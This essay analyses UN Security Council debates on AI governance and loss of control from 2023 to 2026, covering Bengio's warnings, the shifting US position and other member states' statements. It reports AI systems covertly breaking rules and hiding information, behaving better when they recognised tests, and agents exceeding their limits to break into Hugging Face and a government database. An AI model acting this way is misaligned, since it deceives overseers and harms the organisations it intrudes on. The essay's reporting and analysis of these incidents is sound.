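He began by forecasting that, if past trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks "in as little as five years, maybe 10 years", or between 2030 and 2035. He said progress might even speed up because companies had started to use AI in AI research, but added that nobody knows how fast the technology will advance. The United Nations press summary left out the condition about past trends, which makes the forecast sound firmer than it was.

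His central claim was that scientists still don't know how to design AI that will not harm people and will always follow instructions. This is known as the alignment problem. Engineers train a modern AI system on vast numbers of examples and reward the answers they like, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and they cannot be sure what the system will do in a situation they did not foresee.

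Bengio then described three risks from the safety report:

- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controls AI as capable as humans could gain an economic, political or military advantage on a global scale. That might be a company, a country or even an individual.
- **Malicious use.** AI could make it easier to develop chemical and biological weapons or to run persuasive disinformation campaigns. It was already helping with cyberattacks, he said.
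- **Loss of control.** AI that exceeds human abilities, and that nobody has shown to be safe, could come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control" and put all of humanity at risk. He thought governments should plan for this even if the probability is small.

To show that misalignment was already causing harm, he mentioned deepfakes, and chatbots that had endangered people in mental health crises. Only the chatbots are a good example. A chatbot that encourages a desperate person to self-harm is behaving in a way its makers did not want, but a system that produces a deepfake is doing what its user told it to do, so deepfakes are a case of malicious use.

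Bengio wanted far more research into safe AI, and he wanted governments to be able to see and control what companies were developing. He also made two proposals especially suited to the Council. One was to invest in verification technology. Countries that distrust each other will sign an agreement on AI only if each can check that the others are keeping to it, as they do with nuclear weapons. He said researchers were working on this in software and hardware, and he referred members to a brief by the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. For example, a chip might keep a tamper-proof record of its use, so that inspectors could tell whether a data centre had trained a model larger than an agreement allowed. AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material in at least one respect, because anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it in minutes.

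The other proposal was for international "red lines", things that no one may do with AI or allow it to do. Two days earlier Bengio had joined some 200 other experts and public figures, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, in calling for them. He did not tell the Council what the red lines should be. The next day Guatemala's foreign minister suggested three that the Council could consider: AI that repeatedly improves itself, AI that copies itself without human involvement, and AI that helps people create weapons of mass destruction.

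### How have Bengio's claims held up?

Bengio's forecast runs to 2035, so it is too early to judge, but the trends it depended on have continued. When he spoke, the best model on METR's measure of task length was OpenAI's GPT-5, at a little over two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within six months. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where AI is strongest, so they are a narrow sample of "most cognitive tasks".

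Bengio made one clear mistake when he told the Council that a new OpenAI study had found hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems present as facts, to be unavoidable with known designs. The study, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), showed that the usual first stage of training will produce some false statements, but it also states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. It attributes much of the problem to tests that reward lucky guesses and give no credit for "I don't know". The mistake does not undermine Bengio's wider argument, but it left ministers with the impression that a leading company had given up on the problem. Slovenia's president told the meeting soon afterwards that AI "hallucinates all the time".

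His statement that nobody knows how to make AI always follow instructions is still correct, although research published a week before the debate showed progress. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, put models in situations where they could secretly break rules or hide information from the people they were working for. OpenAI's o3 did so in 13 per cent of cases. After the researchers trained it to reason about a set of rules against such behaviour before acting, the figure fell to 0.4 per cent. At that rate, a system that millions of people use would still misbehave often. The models also sometimes recognised that they were in a test and behaved better when they did, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

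The second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, identified the same obstacle. Models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which makes dangerous behaviour harder to find before a release. The report concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was. Bengio chaired this report too, so it is not an independent check on him, but he did not write it alone, and it is more cautious than his speech.

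Five months later, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, exceeding the limits that people had set for them. This was far from the irreversible loss of control that Bengio described, but it supports his more modest point that companies cannot reliably control the systems they already have.

The evidence on malicious use is stronger. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The safety report noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons. This shows that the companies took the danger seriously, but not that anyone has built such a weapon with AI.

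It is less clear that AI is concentrating power in the way Bengio feared. In Raschka's comparison, open-weight models arrived two to six months after comparable closed models. If competitors can catch up that quickly, no company or country keeps a lead for long. But Bengio was thinking of AI that equals or exceeds human abilities. A lead of a few months might matter much more if the leading model could do most of the work of building its successor.

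### Where Bengio and LeCun disagree

LeCun and Bengio never debated in the chamber, so ministers had to work out for themselves where exactly the two disagreed.

| | LeCun, December 2024 | Bengio, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI could surpass people | At some point, probably within 10 to 20 years | Possibly within 5 to 10 years, if trends continue |
| What kind of AI | Systems very different from today's | Whatever the current trends lead to |
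| Whether people will stay in control | Yes, because guardrails will work like unbreakable laws | Nobody knows how to ensure it, and the loss could be permanent |
| Danger from existing AI | Not much greater than from search engines and textbooks | Already real, for example in cyberattacks |

LeCun and Bengio are closer on timing than their reputations suggest. If the UN's transcript places LeCun's "decade or two" correctly, he expected superhuman AI between about 2034 and 2044, and the early end of that range overlaps with the late end of Bengio's. Bengio's forecast will be wrong if the trends continue until 2035 and AI still cannot outdo most people at most cognitive tasks. If investment collapses or progress stalls before then, the forecast will remain untested, because it depends on the trends continuing. People could also disagree about which tasks count.

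LeCun's prediction about the kind of system will be wrong if a language model reaches that level without a fundamentally new design. This may also be hard to settle, because developers keep adding abilities such as memory and step-by-step reasoning to their language models, and at some point LeCun could say that the result is the very different system he had in mind.

The most important disagreement is about control. LeCun said that superintelligent systems will remain under human control. A single system that permanently escaped would prove him wrong, but by then the knowledge would be of little use. Bengio said only that a system could escape, which no number of obedient systems can disprove, so his warning is safer to make than LeCun's reassurance. Bengio did make one claim that research could overturn, which is that scientists do not know how to build AI that reliably follows instructions.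 Someone could publish a method that other researchers try and fail to break. Nobody has done that yet, so LeCun's unbreakable guardrails remain a hope about future engineering.

### Choi's case for smaller AI

Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University who grew up in South Korea, belongs to the same institute as Fei-Fei Li. Like Li, she worried that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models. But Li had mainly wanted governments to give more people access to the computing power and data that these companies have, whereas Choi wanted AI that needs much less of both.

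She argued that the industry had put most of its money and effort into one approach, scaling, which means training ever larger models on ever more data. She accepted that the results were impressive, but said that most of the world's researchers could no longer experiment at the forefront, so science was losing ideas that might have led to better approaches. She said that children do not acquire common sense by "reading endless words on the internet" but by observing the world, and that researchers should look for ways to make AI learn in a similar spirit. LeCun had made a related criticism of language models, but he did not draw a conclusion about their size from it.

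Choi was also concerned that AI leaves some people out, because leading models perform worse in many languages other than English and reflect "narrow cultural assumptions". She thought developers would need to change the training data, the training goals and the tests they use to judge success, because patching a finished model would not fix the problem.

She asked governments to invest in three things:

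- risky research that companies neglect because it might not pay off soon;
- shared public infrastructure, including open data in many languages, tests of how well models handle different cultures, and computing power for universities and countries that lack it;
- people, through fellowships, exchanges, advanced training and joint institutes.

Choi's speech contained almost nothing about war, weapons or the Council's work. She argued for better science and fairer access to AI, which other parts of the UN are better placed to act on. She didn't connect these goals to security, though several governments did by arguing that unequal access to AI leads to instability.

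### Have small models caught up?

Small models had already improved a lot by the time Choi spoke. The *AI Index Report 2025*, from her institute, found that the smallest model able to score above 60 per cent on a common test of general knowledge had 540 billion weights in 2022 and 3.8 billion two years later. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The trend has continued since, with models such as Meta's Muse Glimmer.

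This has brought AI to many more people, but it hasn't necessarily freed them from the companies that build large models. Developers often make a small model by training it on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025, when it released six smaller models alongside its large R1. A university can run one of these cheaply, but DeepSeek first had to pay to develop R1. The most capable models also remain large and expensive, so people with only small models pay less but get abilities that larger models already had.

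Choi was asking for something more ambitious, a way of learning that needs little data and computing power from the start. There are early signs that this can work on narrow problems. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's laboratory in Montreal, published a model with seven million weights. It solved about 45 per cent of a well-known set of visual puzzles, more than several language models thousands of times its size. But she had trained it specifically for such puzzles, and it cannot hold a conversation or write a program. Nobody has shown that a similar method can produce a general-purpose system that competes with the largest models.

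The Swiss public model mentioned earlier is close to what she had in mind on languages. Its developers trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40 per cent of the data in languages other than English, and released it three weeks before the debate. It shows that a public institution can build broad language coverage into a model from the beginning. However, it was not among the strongest models of its time, and a government choosing AI for its hospitals or schools may have to weigh coverage of the local language against general ability.

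### Lee's statement

Lee spoke next, in his national capacity. He repeated Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a cute tiger cub, and said it might grow up to devour us or become a beloved companion like Derpy, the tiger in the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters*. He also compared AI to a knife, which is useful in the hands of a chef and dangerous in the hands of a robber. The knife illustrates the danger of people misusing AI, while the tiger illustrates the danger that AI could turn on its owner, which is closer to Bengio's fear.

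Lee's main worry about inequality was that, if countries were unprepared for AI, a "silicon curtain" could divide the world more severely than the Iron Curtain did. He blamed no one, but the next day the foreign minister of Belarus used the same image to accuse the West of shutting other countries out of the technology.

Lee rejected any attempt to reverse technological progress. He said the "only viable and wise choice" was for countries to compete for their national interest while cooperating for the benefit of humankind. Many governments are trying to do this, but Lee did not say which should prevail when the national interest and the common interest conflict. They would conflict, for example, if a safety test delayed a country's best model by three months while a rival pressed ahead. Bengio's verification technology might help, because a country may be more willing to wait if it can check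 that its rivals are waiting too.

Lee was more positive about military AI than Guterres was. He said it was already making armed forces more precise and efficient, and that it could help prevent conflict by monitoring the spread of weapons of mass destruction. But he warned that if AI escaped human control, the world would face rampant disinformation and a surge in terrorism and cyberattacks, and an AI arms race might make it even less stable. Most of these dangers come from people using AI against each other, so he seems to have meant control in a broader sense than Bengio did.

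The rest of his statement mostly covered Korea's own record, including its work on military AI with the Netherlands and the AI summit it hosted in Seoul in May 2024. He promised to seek an AI initiative in APEC, a group of Pacific economies that Korea was chairing, and said his government wanted a society where everyone benefits from AI.

### Was Korea's framing new?

In December 2024, Korea's ambassador, Hwang Joon-kook, had already warned the Security Council that AI escaping human control could threaten peace in future, as could people abusing it, according to the Council's record. He argued that AI could be an unpredictable threat because its knowledge might be unlimited and its influence unbounded. He also cited the last book by former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, who thought that AI could challenge the entire international system of sovereign states.

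The 2025 concept note was milder on this point. Cha mentioned disinformation, cyberattacks and new weapons of mass destruction, and asked states about the risks of "misuse". The note also refers briefly to AI's "unintended consequences", but it does not mention a loss of human control. A country could have answered all four questions without raising the subject. It came up in the debate mainly because Korea had invited Bengio, and Lee then took it up himself.

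Korea also dropped its earlier criticism of North Korea. Hwang had called it an irresponsible state that might use AI for cyberattacks and weapons programmes, and had accused it of stealing cryptocurrency to pay for them. Lee, whose government had taken office in June 2025, did not mention North Korea in his statement. This fits with Kim's remark to reporters that the debate would not focus on the North, and it made Korea's position less confrontational than it had been nine months earlier.

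Korea's interest in the Council's own role was the larger change. In 2024 Hwang had called for ethical AI, practical principles, shared information and "borderless cooperation by the peoples of the United Nations", but he had not asked the Council to do anything in particular. Blinken had already raised the idea of a Council role at that meeting, when he asked members to help set and eventually enforce norms. In 2025 Korea put the question of the Council's role in writing and opened it to every UN member state. Lee answered it briefly, saying the Council should reassess the security landscape and "seek new collective responses".

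## How far did the American position change between the two meetings?

Later in the same meeting, the United States turned down the kind of collective response Lee had asked for. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said his government "totally" rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

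The United States reversed the position on international rules that Blinken had taken nine months earlier. The other changes are harder to judge without the first American statement to the Council on AI, which Jeffrey DeLaurentis, a senior diplomat at the American mission to the UN, gave in July 2023.

| | DeLaurentis, July 2023 | Blinken, December 2024 | Kratsios, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
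| International rules | Voluntary guidelines; the Council should keep discussing when and how to act against misuse | The Council should help set, update and eventually enforce norms | No centralised control or global governance |
| Catastrophic risk | No mention of it | Destructive cyberattacks and accidental conflict, but nothing about losing control of AI | "So-called existential risk" is an ideological fixation |
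| Military use | Must comply with international law and answer to a human chain of command | Senior officials should oversee it; humanitarian law applies; only humans decide on nuclear weapons | Helps soldiers and leaders decide faster; American law sets the standard |
| Spreading the technology | AI for development and humanitarian aid | Training, data and tools for developers in other countries | Exports of complete American systems to allies and trade partners |

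DeLaurentis mostly described voluntary measures. According to the United Nations record, he cited President Biden's meeting with AI companies that May, a risk-management framework that companies could choose to follow, and a proposed political declaration on military AI. But he also welcomed further Council discussion of "when and how to take action" against governments and other groups that misuse AI. Blinken's 2024 request therefore built on an existing American position, although only Blinken spoke of enforcement.

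The row on catastrophic risk understates the change. Neither DeLaurentis nor Blinken told the Council that people might lose control of AI, so Kratsios had no earlier American warning in the Council to contradict. But the Biden administration had taken the possibility seriously elsewhere. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

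### What Kratsios told the Council

Kratsios spoke for less than five minutes. He began with the benefits Americans should expect from AI and said the United States was determined to lead in building and using the most advanced models. He said AI would have "revolutionary applications for war and for peace", including faster decisions and a better picture of events for soldiers and political leaders.

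He then warned that improper use of AI can weaken deterrence, destabilise relations between states and strengthen "systems of political control and social engineering", according to the United Nations transcript. He promised that American national security agencies would use AI in line with the country's legal protections for privacy and civil liberties.

Kratsios then rejected global governance. He said the way to a better future lay in the freedom of citizens, "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and the sovereignty of nations, not in bureaucratic management. He named three "ideological fixations" that he thought were obstructing progress: social equity, "climate catastrophism" and existential risk. Bengio had told the Council about existential risk within the previous hour or so. Kratsios thanked him for the briefing but did not answer his arguments.

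He ended by saying that the United States wanted to make its AI the "global gold standard" and to help allies and trade partners build their own "sovereign AI ecosystems" from secure American technology. It would export "full-stack" packages, which contain everything a country needs to run AI, from the chips to the finished applications. He called on the other Council members to promote prosperity and security in the same way, through "dealmaking and diplomacy".

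### The policy behind the speech

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, a month after Blinken's meeting. On his first day he revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he ordered his staff to write a plan for keeping the United States dominant in AI. In February, Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

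The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, two months before Kratsios spoke. Its three parts cover faster innovation, construction of data centres and power supplies, and international diplomacy and security. Much of his speech closely follows the plan. Under the plan, the government's standards agency is also to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk-management framework that DeLaurentis had recommended to the Council in 2023.

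The plan takes a milder position on international bodies than Kratsios did in his speech. It criticizes many of them for proposing burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, and says Chinese companies have influenced some of their technical standards. But it also directs American officials to use their position in these bodies to argue for approaches to AI governance that encourage innovation and reflect American values. A diplomat could follow that instruction and still help write international rules, whereas Kratsios left much less room for doing so.

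The plan also addresses some catastrophic risks. It says that the most capable models may help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it assigns testing for these risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration renamed the center in June 2025; it was previously the US AI Safety Institute. The plan calls for research into how AI systems work internally and how to control them, because poorly understood systems are hard to rely on in defence. Carrying out this part of the plan would mean working on several of the problems that Bengio raised, though the plan does not call any of them existential.

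Trump signed the order that set up the export offer on the day the plan appeared. It invites groups of companies to propose packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government supports the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The Biden administration had been more restrictive. In January 2025, less than a month after Blinken told the Council about widening access to AI, it issued a rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, before it took effect, but kept tight controls on sales to China.

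### Does global governance threaten innovation and freedom?

Kratsios argued briefly that broad over-regulation stifles innovation and encourages centralisation. The usual reasoning for the second claim is that every rule brings costs for lawyers, testing and paperwork, which a giant company can absorb and a small one often cannot. Strict rules could then leave AI in the hands of a few firms, an outcome that LeCun, Li and Choi all worried about.

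He also said over-regulation makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". This is a serious point, because if people get much of their information through AI, as LeCun expected, an authority that decides which systems they may use has great power over what they learn. Governments that censor their own citizens would help run such an authority at the UN. The Security Council would be a particularly poor choice, since each of its five permanent members could veto any measure against itself.

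Kratsios's argument is weaker against what states had agreed to. The General Assembly's scientific panel and global dialogue cannot license a model, inspect a data centre or forbid anything. Guterres had gone further at the start of the meeting by asking for coherent global rules and a treaty on autonomous weapons, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. Nobody had proposed a world regulator with the powers that Kratsios described. A month earlier, the United States had let the Assembly create the panel and the dialogue without a vote.

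Concern about concentrated power also applies to the American alternative. Bengio had warned that a single company or country might gain a decisive advantage from AI, and a world that runs on American AI would depend on a few firms and on one government's export decisions. A country that buys a full-stack package can keep its data at home and adapt the models to its own language, but it still needs American suppliers for replacement chips and new models, so the word "sovereign" overstates its independence. Still, many governments may realistically have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, and a better American offer is valuable to them.

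Other members answered Kratsios mostly by stating the opposite view. Denmark's representative spoke immediately after him and supported "a cohesive global framework for AI governance", without mentioning his speech. Russia's representative spoke next. Like the United States, Russia opposed the Council's involvement, but he asked colleagues not to extend that objection to the UN as a whole, which he wanted to coordinate work on AI. He also said that a race to outpace rivals without equal attention to safety could pose an existential risk to humanity. China had called for the UN to play the central role just before Kratsios spoke. The United States therefore disagreed with both of its main rivals and at least one close ally on whether the UN should help govern AI.

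Outside the chamber, NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* presented Kratsios's speech as a clash with the many leaders who had asked for international cooperation that week. Steidler, in *Kratsios On AI*, welcomed the speech and took it to mean that the UN would not dictate American policy and that the United States would lead in AI "in perpetuity", though Kratsios had promised only that his country was determined to lead. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* was not written to defend the American position, but it helps Kratsios's case by pointing out that AI changes faster than diplomats can reach agreement and that the UN designed many of its procedures in the age of the telegram. A government could conclude from this either that the UN is the wrong place to make rules or that states need to start much earlier.

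### What stayed the same

At both meetings, the United States claimed to lead the world in AI, but it described the resulting responsibility differently. According to the UN Security Council record, Blinken said in 2024 that the United States had a responsibility to influence how AI develops because it was home to the leading technology companies, and he wanted a "collective response". In 2025, Kratsios spoke of a responsibility to ensure that AI benefits "all of our fellow citizens".

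Blinken and Kratsios also both warned about repression. Kratsios's phrase "systems of political control" seems to refer to much the same thing as the AI surveillance Blinken had described. DeLaurentis had already told the Council in 2023 that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". Repression is the most consistent theme in the three statements, although only DeLaurentis and Blinken put it in terms of human rights.

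Both administrations also worried about regulation. The American concept note of December 2024 warned that a patchwork of rules could hamper innovation. The Biden administration wanted countries to prevent this by agreeing on common norms, while Kratsios wanted each country to make its own rules, preferably few of them. His approach could produce the patchwork the note warned about. A company selling one model in fifty countries might then face fifty sets of requirements, unless most governments adopt American standards along with American products.

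The main change in the American position on military AI was in the source of the limits. DeLaurentis referred to international law in general, and Blinken to international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and others in war. Kratsios mentioned only American law, though he did not say that international law no longer applied. A month later, the United States told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) that reliable AI would reduce unintended harm in war by giving commanders a clearer view of events. The purpose was the same as before, but Kratsios's speech offered other countries no common commitment by which to judge American conduct.

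That disarmament statement also predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would pioneer an AI system to check whether countries comply with the ban on biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The administration was thus willing to use AI to enforce an international treaty while rejecting international control of AI itself.

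The United States also reversed its position on bias and inequality, though this has received less attention than the other reversals. In 2023 DeLaurentis listed both among the threats that AI could make worse, and the military declaration he promoted asked states to minimise unintended bias. In 2025 Kratsios listed "social equity" as an ideological fixation. Governments that had worked with Washington on discrimination by AI systems lost a partner on that issue, whatever they thought about existential risk.

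### The American presidency of March 2026

The administration hardened its position in early 2026. In February the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of the scientific panel, with only the United States and Paraguay against. A week later Kratsios led the American delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quoted him as saying that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". He also rejected "global governance of AI", which went further than his earlier rejection, in the Council, of attempts by international bodies to take control.

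Kratsios had more to offer on trade. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes his speech as a move from caution about safety towards "AI sovereignty" and economic opportunity, which he had also offered the Council. The United States also joined China and dozens of other countries in the summit's closing declaration, which supported secure and trustworthy AI but contained no binding commitments. The United States evidently objected to institutions with authority over AI, but it could still sign a joint text that created none.

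The United States held the Council's presidency in March 2026 but did not continue the discussion Blinken had begun. On 2 March Melania Trump, the president's wife, chaired a meeting on children, technology and education in conflict, which discussed technology mainly as a way to teach children whose schooling war had interrupted. This fits the administration's preference for talking about what AI can do for people, and it shows that the United States did not object to the Council discussing technology. But the meeting did not address the risks of advanced AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a meeting six months later, under France's presidency, as the Council's first to focus specifically on those risks.

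### September 2026: a new name and the same refusal

France's meeting took place on 23 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The day before, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He accepted that every major technology brings challenges, but mocked people who predict that AI will kill everyone and compared them to those who warn about climate change.

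Trump also announced that AI was now officially called "superintelligence", a word researchers normally use for AI that far exceeds human abilities. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that the country called itself the leader in "frontier superintelligence" at the Council. The United States was using the new name for AI, not announcing that an American company had built a machine of the kind Bengio feared.

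Kratsios spoke for the United States again and repeated the president's rejection almost word for word. According to the Center on International Cooperation, he added that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In 2025 he had objected to control by international bodies, and now he was also wary of where dialogue might lead. He still took part in this discussion and did not ask the Council to stop holding such meetings.

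His treatment of risk had changed a little. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he said worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global structures. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, he also said that his government was taking steps to keep progress safe and responsible, and that countries should make their own arrangements for understanding and using the technology. A year earlier he had treated existential risk as an ideological distraction. This time he argued against the proposed remedies, a more moderate position than Trump had taken the day before.

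By then it was also harder to defend national rules as a complete answer. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. According to The News International, Australia learned of the intrusion only months later. Australia can regulate AI used in Australia, but it has little say in how an American company tests its agents in the United States. Kratsios could reply that American law should deal with American companies and that a world regulator would not necessarily have prevented the intrusion. But a country in Australia's position would still want an agreed way to hear about such incidents quickly, which sovereignty alone does not provide.

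The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, reached the opposite conclusion to Kratsios. He told the Council that the heads of the AI companies were right to say that governments could not leave safety to the companies, and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Like the United States, Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025.

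Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China was open to international oversight within the UN. Isolation in a debate does the United States fairly little harm, though, because it is home to many of the leading AI companies, and global rules that it refuses to join would miss much of the industry they are meant to cover.

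Meanwhile, the United States was discussing AI with China, whose AI industry comes closest to its own. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in mid-September that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. By early October, the Center on International Cooperation was citing a narrow agreement between the two countries on AI incidents. Biden had also dealt directly with Xi, reaching the understanding on nuclear weapons that Blinken reported to the Council in 2024. A bilateral agreement is consistent with Kratsios's rejection of global governance, and in 2025 he had himself recommended "dealmaking and diplomacy". It is harder to reconcile with his description of catastrophic risk as an ideological fixation, because governments do not usually negotiate with their main rival about dangers they consider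 imaginary.

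## Did governments come to see loss of control as a security threat?

A minority of governments had been warning since the Council's first meeting on AI that people might lose control of the technology. Their number did not grow steadily, and Kratsios dismissed existential risk in September 2025. But by September 2026 the Council had held a meeting specifically on loss of control, largely because AI agents had broken out of tests run by the companies that built them.

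### Misuse, failure and escape

Speakers often failed to distinguish between three dangers that need different remedies. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm, as when a terrorist asks a model for help making a pathogen. In failure, a system does its job badly, as when targeting software mistakes a bus for a tank. In escape, or loss of control, a system does things its operators do not want, and they cannot correct or stop it.

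Governments can fight misuse by restricting access to dangerous models and prosecuting offenders. Testing and human supervision help against failure, but they are not enough against escape, because a system may behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and its supervisors may not notice. A country can be well prepared for terrorists who use AI and still have no plan for a system that ignores its operators.

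The phrase "human control" adds to the confusion because in most speeches to the Council it refers only to weapons. Ghana warned in 2023 about "non-human control" of weapons, and Guyana warned in 2024 about weapons that choose their own targets. In both cases an army would give up control on purpose, which is a different problem from losing it.

### Who raised it in July 2023?

Guterres mentioned all three dangers at the first meeting, according to the UN Security Council's record. He spoke at length about terrorists, criminals and states using AI to cause death and destruction, and more briefly about malfunctioning systems. He then said that the creators of generative AI had warned that "much bigger, potentially catastrophic and existential risks lie ahead". Two months earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a one-sentence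 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Of the two invited experts, only Yi Zeng said that AI might escape control. Clark, of Anthropic, said the threats came from misuse and unpredictability, and compared AI developers to people building engines without understanding combustion. Yi Zeng told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term, because nobody had found a way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses. He added that people had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that a solution might take decades. He thought existing systems had no real understanding of anything, but that a machine could cause death without understanding what it is.

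The Council heard this warning partly by chance. Two weeks before the meeting, Security Council Report's *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) still listed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology investor, as the expected experts.

Three of the fifteen members then raised the danger of losing control of AI themselves. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted to stop AI from "running away from us like a wild horse". He said that countries must prevent risks beyond human control and that people should keep "the ability to press the pause button at critical moments". Ecuador's representative described the alignment problem as the question of whether AI will serve or destroy us, and compared it to the questions Einstein and Oppenheimer faced.

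Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, went into the most detail. He said people feared that AI was advancing so fast that it "may no longer be safely controllable", and called this caution warranted. He said some models already had abilities that their makers neither understood nor controlled. He also said models now programmed themselves in a continuous loop of self-improvement, which was wrong in 2023, when engineers still designed and ran each round of training. He was more careful in his proposal, which was that governments should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor the use of AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk.

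Britain, which had called the meeting, did not raise the danger. Cleverly spoke of disinformation, accountability on the battlefield, and AI's possible use in developing weapons of mass destruction. He wanted AI to be "safe and predictable by design" and announced a global summit on AI safety for that autumn. The summit's Bletchley Declaration did warn of harm from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Eight of the fifteen states on the Council in July signed it: Brazil, China, France, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these, only China had clearly named the danger in the Council less than four months earlier. A government's failure to mention the danger in a five-minute speech therefore does not reliably show whether it would sign a warning about it.

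Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, doubted that the Council had anything to discuss. He said he had asked an AI system whether AI threatened international peace, and read out its answer, which listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation but did not mention AI escaping human control. He concluded that attempts to draw a general connection between AI and threats to peace were "somewhat artificial".

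### Why was December 2024 quieter?

In December 2024, only Korea's ambassador said outright that AI might get out of human control. Most other members spoke about misuse. According to the UN Security Council's record, Mozambique warned of disinformation, cybercrime and terrorist networks, France of manipulated information and cyberattacks, and Ecuador of criminals using AI to recruit and to incite violence. Ecuador also mentioned the "uncontrolled development" of AI, but it meant development without regulation. Blinken gave the clearest example of failure rather than misuse, a malfunctioning weapon.

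Slovenia's representative, Ondina Blokar Drobič, came close to Korea's point when she said that, as the Secretary-General had noted, AI was both the greatest opportunity and an "existential threat". Guterres had not used the phrase that morning, and in July 2023 he had attributed the warning about existential risks to the people who build AI. Blokar Drobič did not explain how AI would threaten humanity's existence. Her examples were cyberattacks, disinformation, extremist propaganda and autonomous weapons. She then said the risks were "not speculative or distant" in Gaza, citing reports that AI was selecting targets there.

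China also used milder language than before. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted AI to be "genuinely safe, reliable, fair and under control", but he did not repeat China's earlier references to a wild horse and a pause button. He discussed human control mainly in connection with weapons. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said everyone could agree that "we must not allow AI to dominate human beings and human values", but added that members were far from agreeing on what the threats were.

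The change of tone probably had several causes. Public alarm about AI had been unusually high in the months before the first meeting, after the release of ChatGPT and the extinction statement. By late 2024 the General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI, and many speakers used their time to praise them. The American concept note gave speakers no particular reason to raise the risk of AI escaping human control. LeCun's reassuring briefing can explain little of the change, because most delegations arrive with their speeches already written.

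### What did members say in September 2025?

Bengio's briefing in 2025 put loss of control before the Council again, and this time the British speaker said superintelligence was "on the horizon", according to the United Nations transcript. Neither of the earlier British statements had mentioned AI more capable than people. The phrase gives no date, and a machine can be more capable than people without being out of control. Britain was telling the Council that the technology Bengio worried about was coming, which is only one necessary part of his argument.

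Russia's statement is more surprising, because in 2023 its government had found the whole subject artificial. Its representative now warned that a race to outpace rivals, without equal attention to safety, could put humanity's existence at risk. He did not say whether the danger would come from an AI system that escapes, from one that fails or from a war between the competitors. The warning also suits Russia's interests. Russia is well behind the United States and China in advanced AI, so it would gain if they slowed down. The warning may still be true, but Russia's interest in making it weakens it as evidence of what the Russian government fears.

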